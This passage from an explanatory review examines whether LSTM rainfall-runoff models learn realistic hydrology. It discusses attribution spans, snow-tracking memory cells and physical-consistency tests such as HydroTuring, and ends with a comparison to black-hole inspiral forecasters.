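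Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a separate LSTM for each of two American catchments to predict one day's flow from 365 days of weather. They computed integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline, summed the attributions across weather variables for each day, and found the earliest day on which the total changed by more than a fixed threshold. They defined the span of influence as the time from that day to the prediction.

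In the snowy catchment, the median span grew through the winter to 140–150 days and stayed there during the spring melt, so it reached back roughly to when the snow began to build up. In summer it fell below 10–20 days. In the catchment without snow, it ranged from 10–15 days in the dry season to about 120 days in the wet season. Kratzert and colleagues conclude that these patterns match hydrological understanding.

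The fixed threshold could create part of the seasonal pattern. Integrated gradients have the sum property, so high flows can produce larger credits throughout the window. Consider a hypothetical network in which the daily change in credit shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 30 days. If the change starts at 0.1 in the wet season, it stays above Kratzert and colleagues' threshold of 0.002 for about 117 days. If it starts at 0.004 in the dry season, it stays above the threshold for only about 21 days. The network has the same memory all year, but its measured span changes almost as much as in the catchment without snow.

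The snowy catchment is better evidence of a changing memory, because the measured span grows during the winter while the river is low. Even there, it would be safer to report how many days contain, say, 90% of the total absolute credit. The credit also depends on the reference. Kratzert and colleagues normalised the weather data, so a reference of zeros represents average weather. Higgs and colleagues point out that, with normalised inputs, values near the mean then receive little credit.

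Kratzert and colleagues also found memory cells whose values correlated with snow and soil water. They had no measurements of either, so they used estimates from another hydrological model. In the one example they examined closely, precipitation raised the value of the cell most related to snow, and solar radiation lowered it, mainly when temperatures were around or below freezing. This pattern is more specific than a seasonal correlation, which any quantity with a yearly cycle might show.

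Kratzert and colleagues could not explain why the cells correlated more strongly with groundwater storage in the drier catchment, even though groundwater contributes a smaller share of the flow there. *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall-Runoff Simulations* (2025) adds that there is no guarantee of finding physically meaningful units in a network.

### What agreement with hydrology proves

If an attribution map for spring forecasts highlights inputs from months earlier, the network may be tracking snow, or it may be identifying spring from the past months of temperature and sunlight and predicting the usual high flow. To tell which, an analyst could remove most of the winter's snowfall from the input and leave the spring weather unchanged. A network that tracks snow should then predict much less meltwater.

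Recent studies that tested such responses directly are less reassuring than the 2019 maps. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, measured how an LSTM responds to isolated pulses of rain, temperature and evaporative demand in 672 North American catchments where it forecast well. In over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow even without rain. In snowy catchments, the network often used evaporative demand as a stand-in for melting. Bayati and colleagues list seasonal confounding, where two variables rise together because of the time of year, among the likely causes.

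An attribution that gave temperature this role would look wrong to a hydrologist but would be faithful to the model. Rejecting it as implausible would hide the kind of problem that attribution can help find.

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests physical consistency more broadly, using paired runs in which one input changes. It first shows that an accurate model can still be physically inconsistent. Two simple models fitted to the same river record scored 0.97 and 0.93 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, although the second loses 15% of its water.

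They then tested publicly released weights from a family of flood-forecasting LSTMs. The network failed six of the eleven tests that applied to it. When snow fell as rain instead, its total runoff changed by 8.4% of the precipitation, more than the permitted 5%. After two years without rain, it still predicted a nearly constant flow of 0.3 millimetres a day. In a test with storms up to ten times the largest on record, only 7% of the added rain reached the river, compared with at least 56% in an exact reference model. The network passed other tests, including one that checks whether a storm has any effect before it arrives.

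These failures don't prove that the network has learned the wrong physics of real rivers, because the test catchment and its weather are artificial. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always separate a physical error from a reaction to unfamiliar input. Zeroing an inspiral creates the same problem. The results also depend on the code that supplies missing inputs. For another model, one reasonable choice about a seasonal attribute changed two verdicts. Conventional hydrological models were not clearly better, passing 76% of the tests that applied to them, compared with 74% for the AI-based models.

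In *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models*, Kirchner (2026) proposes a comparison that relies less on expectations. He extracts response functions, which describe how river flow reacts to rain under different conditions, from both the network's predictions and real measurements. Differences between the two show where the network behaves differently from the river. Close agreement is strong evidence of realistic behaviour overall, but it can't prove that the network's predictions depend on the same causes as the river's flow, because both response functions could contain the same seasonal confounding.

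This test is cleaner for black-hole forecasters, because a surrogate model can show how the forecast should change. An analyst could raise one black hole's spin slightly, generate the new inspiral and its true continuation, and check whether the network's forecast changes in the same way. This would test whether the network has learned the physical relationship. Restoring the original inspiral one segment at a time would then show which parts of the input the network needs in order to respond to the spin.
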